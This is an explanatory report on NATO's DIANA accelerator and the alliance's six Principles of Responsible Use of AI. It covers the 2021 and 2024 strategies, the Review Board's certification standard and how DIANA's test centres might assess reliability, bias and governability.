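# NATO DIANA and the alliance's Principles of Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence

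## DIANA, the 2021 AI strategy and its six principles

The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) is a NATO body that looks for companies with technology useful to defence, funds them and puts them in touch with military buyers. Artificial intelligence is one of its fields of interest. In October 2021, when DIANA was still a plan, NATO defence ministers agreed on the alliance's first AI strategy. Under the strategy's six Principles of Responsible Use, military AI should be lawful, subject to human responsibility and accountability, explainable and traceable, reliable, governable, and as free as possible of unintended bias.

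### The Allies, the NATO Enterprise and DIANA

NATO is a military alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America. The name refers both to those countries acting together and to the organisation they have built, and the difference matters for the AI principles. The member states, or Allies, have their own armed forces, laws and procurement offices. The NATO Enterprise consists of the alliance's own bodies, commands and agencies. It owns some equipment, such as a fleet of surveillance aircraft, but nearly all the soldiers and weapons in a NATO operation belong to Allies. A rule for the Enterprise alone would therefore not cover most military AI in the alliance.

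DIANA is part of the Enterprise, but the Allies steer it. Its board has one representative from each member country, and it reports to the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest political body, according to NATO's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)* (2025). NATO leaders agreed to create DIANA at their Brussels summit in June 2021. Foreign ministers endorsed its charter in April 2022, and the leaders endorsed it in Madrid that June. DIANA opened its first three calls for companies in June 2023.

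Each call, or "challenge", starts from a military problem, and companies compete with proposals for solving it. DIANA looks for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The companies it selects get money without giving up shares. They also get access to accelerator sites, where mentors help them build the business, and to test centres, which are laboratories or test ranges where they can validate their products. The NATO Innovation Fund, a legally separate venture capital fund with EUR 1 billion from 24 of the Allies, gives priority to companies that have gone through DIANA.

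The programme has grown quickly. On 10 December 2025, DIANA announced that it had chosen 150 companies from 24 countries for 2026, out of a record 3,680 submissions (NATO DIANA, 2025). The companies work in ten areas, including uncrewed systems, communications, logistics and "data assisted decision making", and can use 16 accelerator sites and more than 200 test centres.

NATO DIANA (2026) opened six new challenges on 1 June 2026, with a deadline of 3 July and a programme start in January 2027. It told applicants on its website to expect outcomes "later this year", but by early December it had announced no members of the 2027 cohort. This is not a sign of delay, since the previous list came out on 10 December. The ten companies that NATO (2026) presented in July belong to a separate challenge. DIANA and Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, are to integrate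 those companies' analytical tools into NATO's own digital environment, so the Enterprise itself is the prospective user.

In October 2026, DIANA signed a memorandum with Ukraine, its first with a partner country, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and NATO DIANA sign a memorandum to deepen defense innovation cooperation* (2026). Ukraine is not a NATO member and was not a party to the alliance's 2021 AI commitments.

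### From five American principles to six for the alliance

The United States adopted principles for military AI before NATO did. In July 2018 the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the US Department of Defense, began 15 months of work on ethical principles for military AI. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) describes public consultations, expert roundtables, a tabletop exercise and a classified "red team" session, in which participants look for weaknesses in a proposal. Officials from close partner countries took part in some of the consultations. In its *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, the board recommended that military AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department adopted these principles in February 2020.

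Eighteen months later, according to Stanley-Lockman, the United States was still the only country that had adopted such principles. France had set out its views at length, Britain and Canada had done so in part, and Germany and the Netherlands had barely begun. She thought these gaps were dangerous for practical reasons. Allies with different views on ethics may field their systems under different legal authorisations and rules of engagement. If one force judges that a partner's system rests on assumptions it does not share, the two may be unable to operate together. A country with stricter limits on what it will develop and send may also seem to the others not to be taking its share of the risk to life.

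NATO's strategy reflects the same concern. In the public summary, NATO says the principles are meant to provide coherence between NATO and the Allies for interoperability, so that forces and equipment from different countries can work together. NATO also had to persuade the public. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted NATO official David van Weel as saying that people at panel discussions had told him they did not trust the military use of AI. He replied that all the Allies subscribe to democratic values. He was asking people to base their trust on who the users are, and written principles at least give outsiders a standard to hold a government to.

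Defence ministers agreed on the strategy on 21 October 2021, together with NATO's first policy on the use of data (NATO, 2021). AI was one of seven technologies the Allies had prioritised, and NATO promised a strategy for each, with the same ethical approach. The next day, NATO presented the AI strategy, the future DIANA and the launch of the Innovation Fund in a single statement (NATO, 2021). NATO had 30 members then. Finland and Sweden attended that week's talks as partners and have since joined.

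The strategy has four aims: to lead by example in responsible use, to speed up the adoption of AI, to protect the Allies' own AI technology, and to guard against malicious use by others. The principles are therefore part of a document that also promotes faster adoption. How the full text balances the two is hard to judge from outside because NATO published only the summary, as Kaushik (2021) pointed out in *NATO Artificial Intelligence Strategy* a month after the meeting. The complete strategy may define terms that the summary leaves open.

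The wording of NATO's six principles clearly shows American influence. Five have a direct counterpart among the five US principles, with "equitable" changed to "bias mitigation", and some phrases are nearly identical. NATO added lawfulness as the sixth. The US has no separate principle for it, though the Department of Defense's *A Closer Look* presents the US principles as helping to uphold legal, ethical and policy commitments.

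### What each principle requires

NATO's summary describes each principle in at most three sentences, without examples. To see what the principles would mean in practice, suppose a start-up writes software that scans drone video and marks vehicles and people who may be armed, and one Ally's army wants to buy it.

Lawfulness means that the development and use of AI must comply with national and international law. NATO mentions human rights law and international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict and obliges forces to distinguish fighters from civilians. The qualifier "as applicable" matters because the Allies are not all bound by the same rules. For example, Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Most Allies are parties, but the United States and Türkiye are not. For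 the drone software, the army's lawyers would have to examine whether soldiers can lawfully rely on its marks when they choose targets, and the start-up would have to tell them honestly what the software cannot distinguish. In its plan for autonomous systems, NATO also aligned itself with guiding principles that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed in 2019, which affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems. The principle of lawfulness creates no new law, so an army that ignored it would be breaking rules that already bind it.

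The second principle, responsibility and accountability, requires people to develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", a phrase taken word for word from the US text. It also requires "clear human responsibility", but does not define "appropriate" or specify which human is responsible. In the American version, Defense Department personnel remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI. NATO's version could apply to a programmer, a procurement official, a commander or the soldier at the screen. To apply the principle, the army in the example would have to decide in advance who is responsible. It could name the officer who decides whether a marked person is a target, and have the software log who accepted or rejected each mark. Without such a record, everyone involved in a mistake could easily blame someone else or the machine.

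The explainability and traceability principle covers both why a system produced a given output and the record of how it was developed. NATO wants AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methodologies, sources and procedures. It does not specify for whom, though an engineer and a sergeant need very different explanations. The US text, as worded in AQMEN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), is more specific. It requires that "relevant personnel" understand the technology, and it calls for "auditable" methods and design documentation. NATO's principle mentions neither auditable methods nor design documentation. It refers instead to verification, assessment and validation "at either a NATO and/or national level", which suits an alliance where each member does its own checking. The start-up would have the fairly routine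 task of recording what footage was used for each version of the software, who labelled it and what changed between versions, and giving that record to whoever evaluates the product.

Reliability comes closest to an engineering requirement. An AI application must have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and its safety, security and robustness must be tested within those use cases throughout the system's life. The start-up and the army would therefore have to write down what the software is for, such as daylight video of open country from a certain height. Using it at night over a city would be a different use case and would need its own tests. A major update would also need new tests. NATO replaced "effectiveness" in the American formula with "robustness", which is roughly the ability to keep working when conditions are poor or an enemy interferes. The change fits a later passage of the summary,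 which links reliability to protection against manipulation and sabotage and recommends security audits for "stress-testing". The principle sets no error rate or minimum amount of testing, and leaves both to "established NATO and/or national certification procedures". A year after the strategy, ministers tasked a new Review Board with writing a certification standard for AI.

A governable system is one that people can keep within its intended function. NATO's principle calls for appropriate interaction between human and machine, the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the ability to take steps when a system behaves in unintended ways. Because the interaction need only be "appropriate", the principle neither requires a person to approve each of a system's actions nor bans weapons that act without such approval. An Ally that wants either rule has to find it elsewhere. NATO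 also loosened the American wording on shutdown. The US text requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate" such a system, while NATO's gives these only as examples of steps to take. The looser version is easier to satisfy, but there is a reasonable case for it, since switching off a system in the middle of an operation can be more dangerous than restricting it. The developer of the drone software might build in a warning for sudden jumps in the share of people it marks, and a control that turns off the marking but keeps the video running. The army would have to train its operators to use both.

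The bias mitigation principle requires "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias in the development and use of AI and in data sets. The US text is shorter and mentions only bias in AI capabilities, so NATO added the explicit reference to data. Suppose the start-up trained its software mostly on footage from one region. Elsewhere, the software might mistake a farmer's tools for a rifle, or ordinary local dress for a uniform. One concrete step would be to compare the rate of false alarms across regions and groups of people, and to collect more footage where the rate is high. The principle sets no target for how low the rate must be. Because it covers only "unintended" bias, it allows deliberate distinctions, which the software needs to tell soldiers from civilians. The principle's scope is also a little uncertain. It covers "any" unintended bias, but the summary later mentions only bias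 against individual traits such as gender and ethnicity. A detector that fails in snow would fall under the first description but not the second, though the reliability principle would cover it.

### Who made the commitment, and for what

The strategy introduces the principles with the words "Allies and NATO commit", which covers the member states and the NATO Enterprise but not companies. A footnote to the summary defines the private sector broadly enough to include start-ups and venture capital, but the strategy treats companies as partners for cooperation, not as parties to the commitment. The principles would bind the start-up in the example only if an Ally or a NATO body passed them on, for instance in a contract.

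The individual NATO principles do not specify who must act. AI applications "will be developed and used" lawfully, and steps "will be taken" against bias. The US principles name an actor in nearly every line, either the department or its personnel, which is easier for a single ministry with one chain of command than for 30 governments. As a result, when something goes wrong with a system that one Ally built, another bought and a NATO command used, the NATO principles do not settle which of the three failed to meet them.

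The commitment covers AI applications that Allies and NATO "develop and consider for deployment". The more natural reading is that either activity is enough. A strict reading would require both, which would exclude a product bought from a start-up. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the summary, in which the principles apply to all types of AI applications and the private sector leads in developing the technology. Even the broader reading leaves a gap in early development. A company may work on a prototype for years before any Ally considers deploying it, and no party to the commitment is necessarily involved during that time.

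The principles apply "at the various stages" of an application's life cycle, from design and data collection through testing and use to withdrawal. So an army could not meet them with one inspection at purchase, particularly for software that changes with every update.

The strategy's summary treats the Allies and the NATO Enterprise differently. For the Allies, the principles "should be considered a baseline", so an Ally may be stricter, and the summary acknowledges that some already have national principles. NATO made a more definite commitment for itself, to carry out risk or impact assessments before it deploys AI, and the summary contains no matching duty for the Allies. The Review Board's remit reflects the same distinction. When ministers set up the board in October 2022, they charged it with governing AI and data "across the NATO Enterprise", as NATO put it at the time.

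The principles do not change anyone's legal position. According to the summary, they "do not affect or supersede" existing national and international obligations, so a government cannot excuse a breach of humanitarian law by showing that it followed the six principles, and someone harmed by a military AI system gains no new claim from them. The summary sets no penalty for an Ally that falls short and does not require Allies to report on compliance. Any force the principles have must come from the Allies' own rules and contracts, and from pressure between governments.

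DIANA appears once in the summary, in a sentence suggesting that national AI test centres under the "forthcoming" accelerator "could support NATO's AI ambition". That sentence is about helping NATO adopt AI and gives DIANA no role in applying the principles to the companies it would fund. A later passage, in the part of the strategy on safe and responsible use, is firmer about "the NATO AI Test Centre(s)" developing best practices for the Allies. The ministers did not specify whether these were to be the same centres as DIANA's.

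## The Review Board and its certification standard

NATO defence ministers established the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board on 13 October 2022, a year after the alliance agreed on the principles, to make them usable. NATO announced that the board's first task would be to develop a "user-friendly" certification standard for responsible AI. The standard would set out steps for NATO's own bodies to follow, and those bodies would do most of the checking themselves rather than relying mainly on an outside inspector to test products and issue certificates.

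### Members and aims

Each member state nominates one person to the board. According to NATO, nominees can come from government, academia, companies or civil society, and their expertise can range from data analytics to philosophy. When work on the standard began in early 2023, the representatives included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethics experts (NATO, 2023). NATO's own experts also took part, as did representatives of Finland and Sweden, which were still waiting to join the alliance. This mix makes sense because an engineer can judge whether a test of drone software was adequate, but not whether an army may lawfully rely on the result.

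The board has three aims. It should build trust among the public, innovators and military users of AI. It should guide the adoption of responsible AI by translating the six principles into standards and good practices that give Allies and the NATO Enterprise a common baseline. It should also be a forum where they exchange experience. The ministers' announcement gave the board the task of "governing" AI in the Enterprise, but the board's founding text gives it a smaller role, as a "focal point" for NATO's efforts to govern AI that contributes by "helping operationalise" the principles. The people who run AI projects remain in charge of them.

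### How the procedure should work

The board starts by writing toolkits for the NATO Enterprise, and the certification standard is one of the most important. To write the standard, the board draws on NATO's experience with particular uses of AI, input from NATO bodies, and good practice elsewhere, including in civilian organisations.

Project owners in the Enterprise then periodically assess their own AI and data projects for adherence to the six principles. The founding text does not require them to wait for the standard, so they could begin before the board had finished writing it. Once the board issues the standard, NATO bodies must also ensure that they comply with it.

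The board collects information from its work with the Enterprise, then shares it with Allies, and each Ally decides whether to use the toolkits at home. If a NATO command commissioned the drone software, its project owner would therefore have to assess the project against the principles, but an Ally's army buying the same software would have to follow the board's procedure only if that Ally had chosen to adopt the tools.

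The published procedure has many gaps. NATO gives the board no published power to inspect a project, veto it or penalise a project owner who fills in the assessment carelessly. "Periodically" could mean every three months or every three years. The founding text does not specify who reads the self-assessments, what happens when a project owner reports that a system falls short, or who would issue a certificate. Internal NATO rules may settle some of these points, but outsiders cannot check.

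NATO has a stricter requirement for information security. *Cybersecurity Standards According to NATO Requirements* (Mykolas Romeris University, Lithuania, 2026) explains that a designated authority must certify that a system meets NATO's security requirements before anyone deploys it on infrastructure the alliance controls. This applies to AI too. According to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*, the NATO Security Accreditation Board granted full accreditation to the Maven Smart System, an AI platform that connects command and control systems across the NATO Enterprise. Such accreditation concerns the protection of information and systems, and does not establish that the outputs are explainable or free of unintended bias. The Review Board has no comparable published power over those questions.

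### What a process standard can establish

The certification standard is to be a process standard, which prescribes steps for an organisation to take rather than a score for a product to reach. A civilian example is IEEE 7000, on addressing ethical concerns during system design. Street and Bjelogrlic (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, consider it useful for designing ethical systems but note that it gives no specific guidance on building fairness or privacy into an algorithm.

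Street and Bjelogrlic draw on their experience as AI developers at the NCI Agency, NATO's technology agency, to propose a framework that shows what such a process could look like inside NATO. They give their personal views, and the framework is not the board's standard. A development team first places its application in a risk tier by asking what happens when the AI is wrong and how much the application matters to the organisation's core work. A tool that collects public information for an analyst needs less scrutiny than one that fires a missile interceptor. The tier helps the team decide which checks on a list are required, recommended or unnecessary. The checks cover the data, the model, explainability, fairness and the way the AI fits into larger systems, and the team keeps an audit trail of its decisions. A colleague can review some of the work, but for riskier applications the reviewer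 is more often independent of the team. The team can skip a required check that does not apply or is not feasible if it documents the reason.

A hypothetical example shows the limits of this approach. Two start-ups sell software for marking armed people in drone video. The standard requires them to compare false alarms across regions, record the results and have someone review them. The first team finds that its software wrongly marks 1 in 100 unarmed people in every region. The second finds the same rate in one region but 1 in 10 in another, records this, and notes that it should collect more footage. Both meet the standard because they followed the process. A buyer would learn from a certificate that each team looked for the problem and has a record the buyer can ask for. The buyer would not learn which product to choose, whether the test footage resembles the place where soldiers will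 use the software, or whether a particular use is lawful.

There are still good reasons to prefer a process standard. When ministers set up the board, NATO was piloting AI in cyber defence, climate change and imagery analysis, and no single error rate would make sense for all of those. Street and Bjelogrlic likewise think that AI applications, models and data sets vary too much for one detailed set of checks. A team can also repeat the same steps after every software update, whereas an old test score describes only an old version. But Street and Bjelogrlic warn that their process is not guaranteed to find every problem. They also think that responsible AI requires tests that allow independent validation, but a project owner's self-assessment cannot provide that.

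### Trust and "unnecessary barriers"

The board must build trust, but NATO also instructed it not to "raise unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) finds that governments buying military AI face similar pressures, which it calls the "need for speed" and the "need for responsibility".

One reason to avoid barriers is competition with autocracies. Herzog and Kunertova (2024), in *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, report that analysts fear accidents and unethical use will become much more likely if autocracies master technologies such as AI first. On that view, a slow procedure at NATO is a moral problem as well as a military one. Another reason is the work that checks require. Street and Bjelogrlic observe that validating a complex model usually takes a great deal of time and effort, and that some steps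 may be impossible. If NATO demanded the same paperwork for a translation tool as for targeting software, staff would have good reason to treat it as a formality.

Trust also has practical value. Street and Bjelogrlic argue that commanders will not adopt AI they do not trust, and that civilians will lose trust in forces that use AI the public does not trust. NATO needs the confidence of technology companies as well. In October 2022, the month ministers established the board, Boston Dynamics and other robot makers pledged not to weaponise their products. Herzog and Kunertova found that the pledge prompted NATO officials to think about how to improve their reputation in the private sector. Engineers uneasy about military work may be more willing to take part if they can see which checks a customer has to pass.

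The two aims are compatible for much of NATO's work with AI, because checks that scale with risk place little burden on low-risk projects. They are harder to reconcile when a dangerous system needs a check that takes a long time. Three months of independent testing for targeting software is a barrier, and NATO has not said publicly when a barrier counts as unnecessary. The instruction is a good reason to shorten forms for harmless projects, but not to leave high-risk systems to self-assessment, because a project owner under pressure to deliver has an interest in a favourable answer.

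Agreeing on where to draw that line has probably become harder. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, describes a growing gap between a US policy that puts speed first and a European one that emphasises safe, transparent and accountable use. It argues that competition with China has led the United States to cast aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. A small example of the change is the US defence department's self-evaluation toolkit for AI projects, which used to be called the Responsible AI Toolkit and is now the AI Assurance Toolkit. An earlier description on Tradewind AI, a US website for defence AI, said the toolkit helped teams find "potential risks and ethical considerations". The newer description drops "ethical considerations" from that phrase, though it still refers to the department's ethical principles. The board has one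 nominee from each Ally, so it has to find a standard that suits both sides, and a light one may be easier to agree on than a strict one.

### A deadline at the end of 2023

The board met on 7 February 2023 to start developing the standard and was due to complete it by the end of that year. NATO said the standard would help "industries and institutions across the Alliance" keep new AI and data projects in line with international law and NATO's values. This was a wider audience than in the founding text, which describes toolkits for the NATO Enterprise and for Allies who want them, and treats the private sector as a source of good practice. The announcement did not oblige companies to use the standard, but suggested that they would be able to read it.

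NATO also promised "concrete checks and balances", notably for governability, traceability and reliability. These are among the easier principles to turn into engineering tasks, because a developer can keep a record of training data or test an off switch. Lawfulness is harder, because developers cannot use a checklist to determine in advance whether every use of a system will be lawful.

On 28 November 2023, van Weel told journalists that NATO still expected to complete the standard by the end of the year, according to the defence technology news site C4ISRNET. As of early December 2026, NATO appears not to have published the standard or announced that the board has finished it.

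The documents from the intervening years do not settle whether the standard exists. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a presentation from NATO headquarters, lists milestones in NATO's technology policy up to May 2024, including the creation of the board but not a finished standard. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 names "standards, assessment templates, review processes" among its desired outcomes but does not mention the board or its standard. As of October 2025, the NATO Library's list of AI news included the start of work on the standard but not its completion, which is weak evidence because a news list can easily omit something. MRU's 2026 overview of the rules for AI systems in NATO environments covers security accreditation and several technical standards, but no responsible AI certificate.

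Some of the board's tools may well be in use inside NATO. Nguyen's presentation listed "assessments" among the things the board produces and encouraged its audience to "request assessments" of AI applications. The board may have finished the standard and kept it internal, replaced it with these assessments, or not finished it. Secrecy would not be unusual, since MRU notes that NATO's main cybersecurity policies are classified or restricted. But those policies protect secrets, while the standard was supposed to reassure the public and help industry, which is hard to do with a document they cannot read. NATO can publish related guidance, as it showed in August 2025 when it approved a public version of its Data Quality Framework. Allies have also published their own material, including the American toolkit and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on putting its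 responsible AI policy into practice.

### The gap between principles and practice

Even a published standard would face a problem that researchers have raised about military AI principles in general. *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* (2025), by Herwin Meerveld, Roy Lindelauf and colleagues in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, describes a "problematic gap" between high-level principles and the norms that govern the use of AI in operations. Those norms depend heavily on context, so developers and soldiers may agree with every principle and still not know what responsible use means in a particular operation. The paper therefore opposes a single standard for all cases and proposes the Military AI Responsibility Contextualization (MARC) framework for working out what responsibility requires in a given setting.

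In a related policy note, *Context is Everything*, Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025) use explainability at sea and in space operations as an example. A ship's crew with seconds to decide whether to fire at an incoming missile cannot study an explanation that an analyst could examine for an hour.

The board's plan partly addresses this criticism. NATO told the board to translate principles into practice and learn from particular use cases, and it chose a process standard, which can leave room for context. Street and Bjelogrlic's framework shows how that might work, since each team decides which checks matter for its own application. If the standard required a step such as "decide what explanation the user needs", the ship's developers would at least have to consider the question. They still would not know how much explanation a crew can absorb in a few seconds, or how much accuracy to give up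 to provide it. To learn that, they would need worked examples from comparable operations, tested with real crews. The board could collect such examples from NATO's own projects, but it has published none.

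## What the 2024 strategy asks of DIANA and its test centres

NATO leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy at their Washington summit in July 2024 and left the six principles unchanged. DIANA, which had appeared in one sentence of the 2021 summary, now had three jobs: to contribute to NATO's plans for using AI, to provide places to test it, and to encourage companies to build it responsibly.

### Nine outcomes instead of six

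NATO revised the strategy so soon because of advances in generative AI, systems that produce text, computer code, images or audio. It presented the new text, released on 10 July, as a response to these advances. The strategy distinguishes narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, from foundation models, which can perform many. It also raises problems that the 2021 summary did not, such as a possible shortage of good public training data, and the technical and governance difficulties of using civilian dual-use products in a military setting. The last problem directly concerns DIANA, but NATO offers no specific remedy.

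The four aims barely changed, while the number of desired outcomes rose from six to nine. Four of the nine concern adoption: more uses of AI in the NATO Enterprise, measurable steps to integrate AI into Allied forces, a trained workforce, and AI systems that work together. Three concern responsible use: tools for applying the principles, an alliance-wide testing system, and a larger part in shaping international norms. The other two are a better understanding of AI and measures to deal with its convergence with other new technologies. NATO used the word "measurable" only for integrating AI, not for responsible use. Because the 2021 summary did not list the original six outcomes, outsiders cannot tell exactly which of the nine are new.

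### Well-defined uses for general-purpose models

The reliability principle requires AI applications to have "explicit, well-defined use cases" and to be tested within them. NATO wrote it a year before ChatGPT came out. A language model that can translate, summarise reports and write code has no single use, so the principle looks like a poor fit.

A language model can still meet the requirement for a well-defined use, because the principles cover AI "applications", not models. A headquarters could approve a model for translating supply requests from Polish into English, test it on such requests and forbid all other uses. That use is as well defined as marking vehicles in drone video. Using the same model to summarise intelligence reports would be another application and would need its own tests.

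This reading limits the value of a general-purpose model, since much of its appeal is that staff can use it for tasks nobody listed in advance. An officer who pastes a draft plan into the translation tool and asks for the plan's weak points is no longer using the tool for the purpose that was tested. The headquarters could replace the open chat window with a fixed form, but then it would lose most of the flexibility it paid for. It may also be unable to inspect the supplier's training data, although the bias mitigation principle covers data sets. NATO is likely to face this problem often, because under its Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026 it prefers to obtain digital capabilities as services or buy them off the shelf, and to create new ones only as a last resort.

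So the principle works for a general-purpose model with a narrow job, but much less well for an open-ended assistant. The 2024 strategy acknowledges the difference between the two kinds of AI, but NATO did not adjust the principles to reflect it or publicly explain how to apply them.

### DIANA's three jobs

NATO expects its AI use cases to "benefit from outcomes" of DIANA's challenge areas. The clearest example is the challenge in which ten companies are to supply tools for NATO's own digital environment. Halldale's *NATO Selects Ten Companies for Decision Challenge* describes their products as AI and software for Allied warfighters.

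The 2027 call could lead to very different uses. Innovate UK Business Connect's *NATO Defence Innovation Accelerator (DIANA) 2027 cohort* lists AI-assisted casualty triage, AI that helps track and classify objects in surveillance data, and decision support for engaging drones and missiles. The strategy requires the Enterprise's use cases to adhere to the principles, but "will benefit" is little more than a prediction, which DIANA can fulfil by running its challenges as before.

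The wording on test centres is firmer. In 2021, NATO wrote that national AI test centres under DIANA "could support" its ambitions. Under the 2024 strategy, the new testing system "will utilize" DIANA's network. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) calls the new passage "much more detailed and directive". Even so, NATO could meet the commitment by using a handful of the centres. The commitment does not require every centre to test AI, or any product to pass a test before a company sells it.

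The strategy uses its weakest verb for the task most closely tied to the principles. Allies, DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund "can" obtain AI solutions from companies and "encourage" industry to build systems in accordance with the principles. This permits DIANA to act but does not require it to, so DIANA would not breach the strategy if it never mentioned the principles to a company.

### What a laboratory can measure

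The strategy's term for this work is testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The public text does not define these overlapping terms, but an invented example shows how engineers commonly use them. Suppose a start-up sells software that picks out hostile vessels in radar and camera data. Testing means running the software and recording what it does. Evaluation means judging whether the results are good enough for the navy's purpose. Verification means checking the product against its specification, such as a two-second response time. Validation means finding out whether the product helps a crew at sea. Software that works poorly in fog could pass verification but fail validation if the specification did not cover fog.

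To judge reliability, a test centre would first need a written use case that specifies the waters, the sensors, the weather and what the crew does after an alarm. It would run the detector on data the developers had never seen and count the missed ships and false alarms. It would then repeat the count at night, in fog and with the radar jammed. This takes a lot of data, because a detector that catches 95 of 100 hostile ships could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

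A navy needs more than exact error rates to know how far to trust an alarm. Suppose the invented detector catches 95% of hostile ships and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The table gives its average results in two places.

| | Busy shipping lane | Waters near an enemy fleet |
|---|---|---|
| All ships | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Hostile ships | 10 | 100 |
| Hostile ships flagged | 9.5 | 95 |
| Other ships flagged | 199.8 | 18 |
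| Share of alarms that are right | 4.5% | 84% |

The software is the same in both places, but the shipping lane has 9,990 harmless ships, and 2% of them is far more than the total number of hostile ones. For 84% of alarms in the lane to be right, the start-up would have to cut the share of harmless ships it wrongly flags from 2% to about 0.018%. The navy could still use the detector to decide where to send a patrol aircraft, since checking some 209 ships is much easier than checking 10,000, but it could not treat an alarm as a reason to fire. Near the enemy fleet, an alarm is much more likely to be right, but about one in six is still wrong.

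A laboratory can easily overlook this, because it needs many hostile ships in its sample to measure the detection rate. If half the ships in the sample are hostile, about 98% of the alarms are right, but that figure is almost no guide to the share that would be right in the shipping lane. This is a good reason for the reliability principle to tie testing to a stated use.

Machine learning also makes testing harder. Breaking Defense points out that algorithms can modify themselves as they take in new data, often in ways their programmers cannot follow. But many systems stay fixed between updates, which makes them easier to test.

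Governability depends on the crew as well as the software. A test centre could show the detector scenes outside its use case and measure how often it warns that something is unfamiliar. It could introduce a fault and time how long the crew takes to notice it and switch the detector off. It could also count how often tired operators accept a false alarm. These tests need real users, and DIANA's network has some. NATO's *DIANA Network*, a list of test centres that joined in 2023 and 2024, includes the Royal Netherlands Army and military exercises in Estonia.

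For bias mitigation, the centre would compare false alarms across groups, such as fishing boats from different countries. Language models are harder to test because biased answers are harder to count than false alarms, and a model may behave differently in another language. *Mind the Language Gap* (Buscemi, Lothritz and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated way to test language models for bias in languages with plenty of data and languages with little. NATO would need such tests because it has 32 member countries, and good results in English may not carry over to Estonian.

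No laboratory can test lawfulness, or responsibility and accountability. Whether a captain may lawfully fire on a ship the software has flagged depends on the conflict, the rules of engagement and what else the captain knows. A laboratory can give the navy's lawyers the software's error rates. It can also check that the software records who accepted each alarm, but not that anyone will be held accountable for a mistake. Explainability and traceability are partly testable. A tester can read the development records and ask operators what an alarm means, but someone has to decide what counts as "appropriately understandable".

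In the revised strategy, NATO nevertheless expects Allied testing facilities to determine whether an application is safe to use and follows the principles, and it exempts none of the six. On a more modest reading, a facility might examine how a navy assigns responsibility, since NATO mentions testing under "procedural" as well as technological conditions. The result would apply only to that navy, so the next buyer would need a new examination.

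### What the test centres do now

DIANA's network grew from 90 test centres to 182 in March 2024, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026). Dumitrescu reported in *Romania strengthens position in NATO’s innovation network* (2026) that DIANA's board has approved a 2027 budget that includes five new centres in Romania.

Most centres on NATO's list do not specialise in AI. They include a Canadian wind tunnel, a Slovenian welding laboratory and a Belgian centre for cancer biology. The exceptions include GATE in Bulgaria, a neurotechnology and AI group in Madrid, and an AI centre at the University Politehnica of Bucharest (UPB). UPB's *Test Center* advertises a simulator for autonomous driving, data sets for testing and validation, computing power and an initial set of explainable AI tools. These could help a company work on reliability and explainability, but UPB does not offer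 them as a way to test systems against NATO's principles.

Civilian researchers are building tools that come closer. The University of Luxembourg's *New open-source tool accelerates testing for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2026) describes software that lets an organisation set up its own environment for testing whether an AI system is trustworthy and compliant. The university developed it with the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology, where Buscemi works. Both institutions have units on DIANA's list, but the tool is a civilian project.

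As of early December 2026, neither NATO nor DIANA appears to have published an example of a test centre assessing a product against the six principles. Some centres may have done so without publishing the results, since companies have commercial reasons to keep them private. The principles include no thresholds, so a centre would have to set its own pass mark.

Companies also have little reason to request such a test. DIANA's *Test Centres* presents the network as a place to validate products, collect feedback and speed up development, and mentions neither AI nor the principles. Companies can compete for extra money to pay the centres' fees, but DIANA offers it for work that moves a product towards adoption. In DSEI Gateway's *NATO DIANA* (2025), DIANA's head, James Appathurai, named contracts and progress in technology readiness level among the measures of success. That level rates how close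 a technology is to use on a scale from 1 to 9, and a product can move up the scale despite having a bias that no buyer has asked about.

### Newer policy and the Ankara declaration

NATO has not replaced the 2024 strategy. Its innovation page, updated on 30 November 2026, still presents the 2021 and 2024 documents as its AI strategies. The same page describes the Rapid Adoption Action Plan of June 2025, under which Allies aim to bring new products into their forces within 24 months. The plan provides for "NATO standards of approval that build trust". Those standards could include the six principles, but NATO does not say that they will.

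The Alliance Digital Strategy is newer and deals directly with AI. Under it, the alliance shall promote and accelerate AI in its digital services "with consideration for" the principles. This is weaker than the 2024 wording, which requires use cases to adhere to them, because a project owner can consider a principle and then set it aside. NATO bodies "shall strive" to apply the digital strategy, while Allies are only advised and encouraged to do so. The advice becomes mandatory when an Ally joins the shared networks for a NATO-led operation, but the stated purpose is interoperability, and the wording on AI still requires only consideration. NATO's indicators of progress include gains in effectiveness from AI but not adherence to the principles.

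Six months later, on 8 July 2026, Allied leaders said in *The Ankara Summit Declaration* that they are "adopting powerful AI models", but did not mention responsible use. The declaration is short and also covers Ukraine, Iran and defence spending, so the omission alone is weak evidence of a change in policy. The wording is stronger evidence, because the leaders described adoption as already under way, although NATO has not announced that the testing system it promised in 2024 is ready. They also referred to models rather than applications, and a tester cannot apply the reliability principle without knowing what a model is for.

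A tester also needs access to the model. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US government decides which Allies can use the models most capable in cyber operations, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. ICDS argues that European Allies must be able to use AI, especially advanced models, in defence without the United States. It adds that Europeans had assumed the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with the agreed principles. A European test centre could check that assumption, but only if the supplier and the US government let it examine the product.

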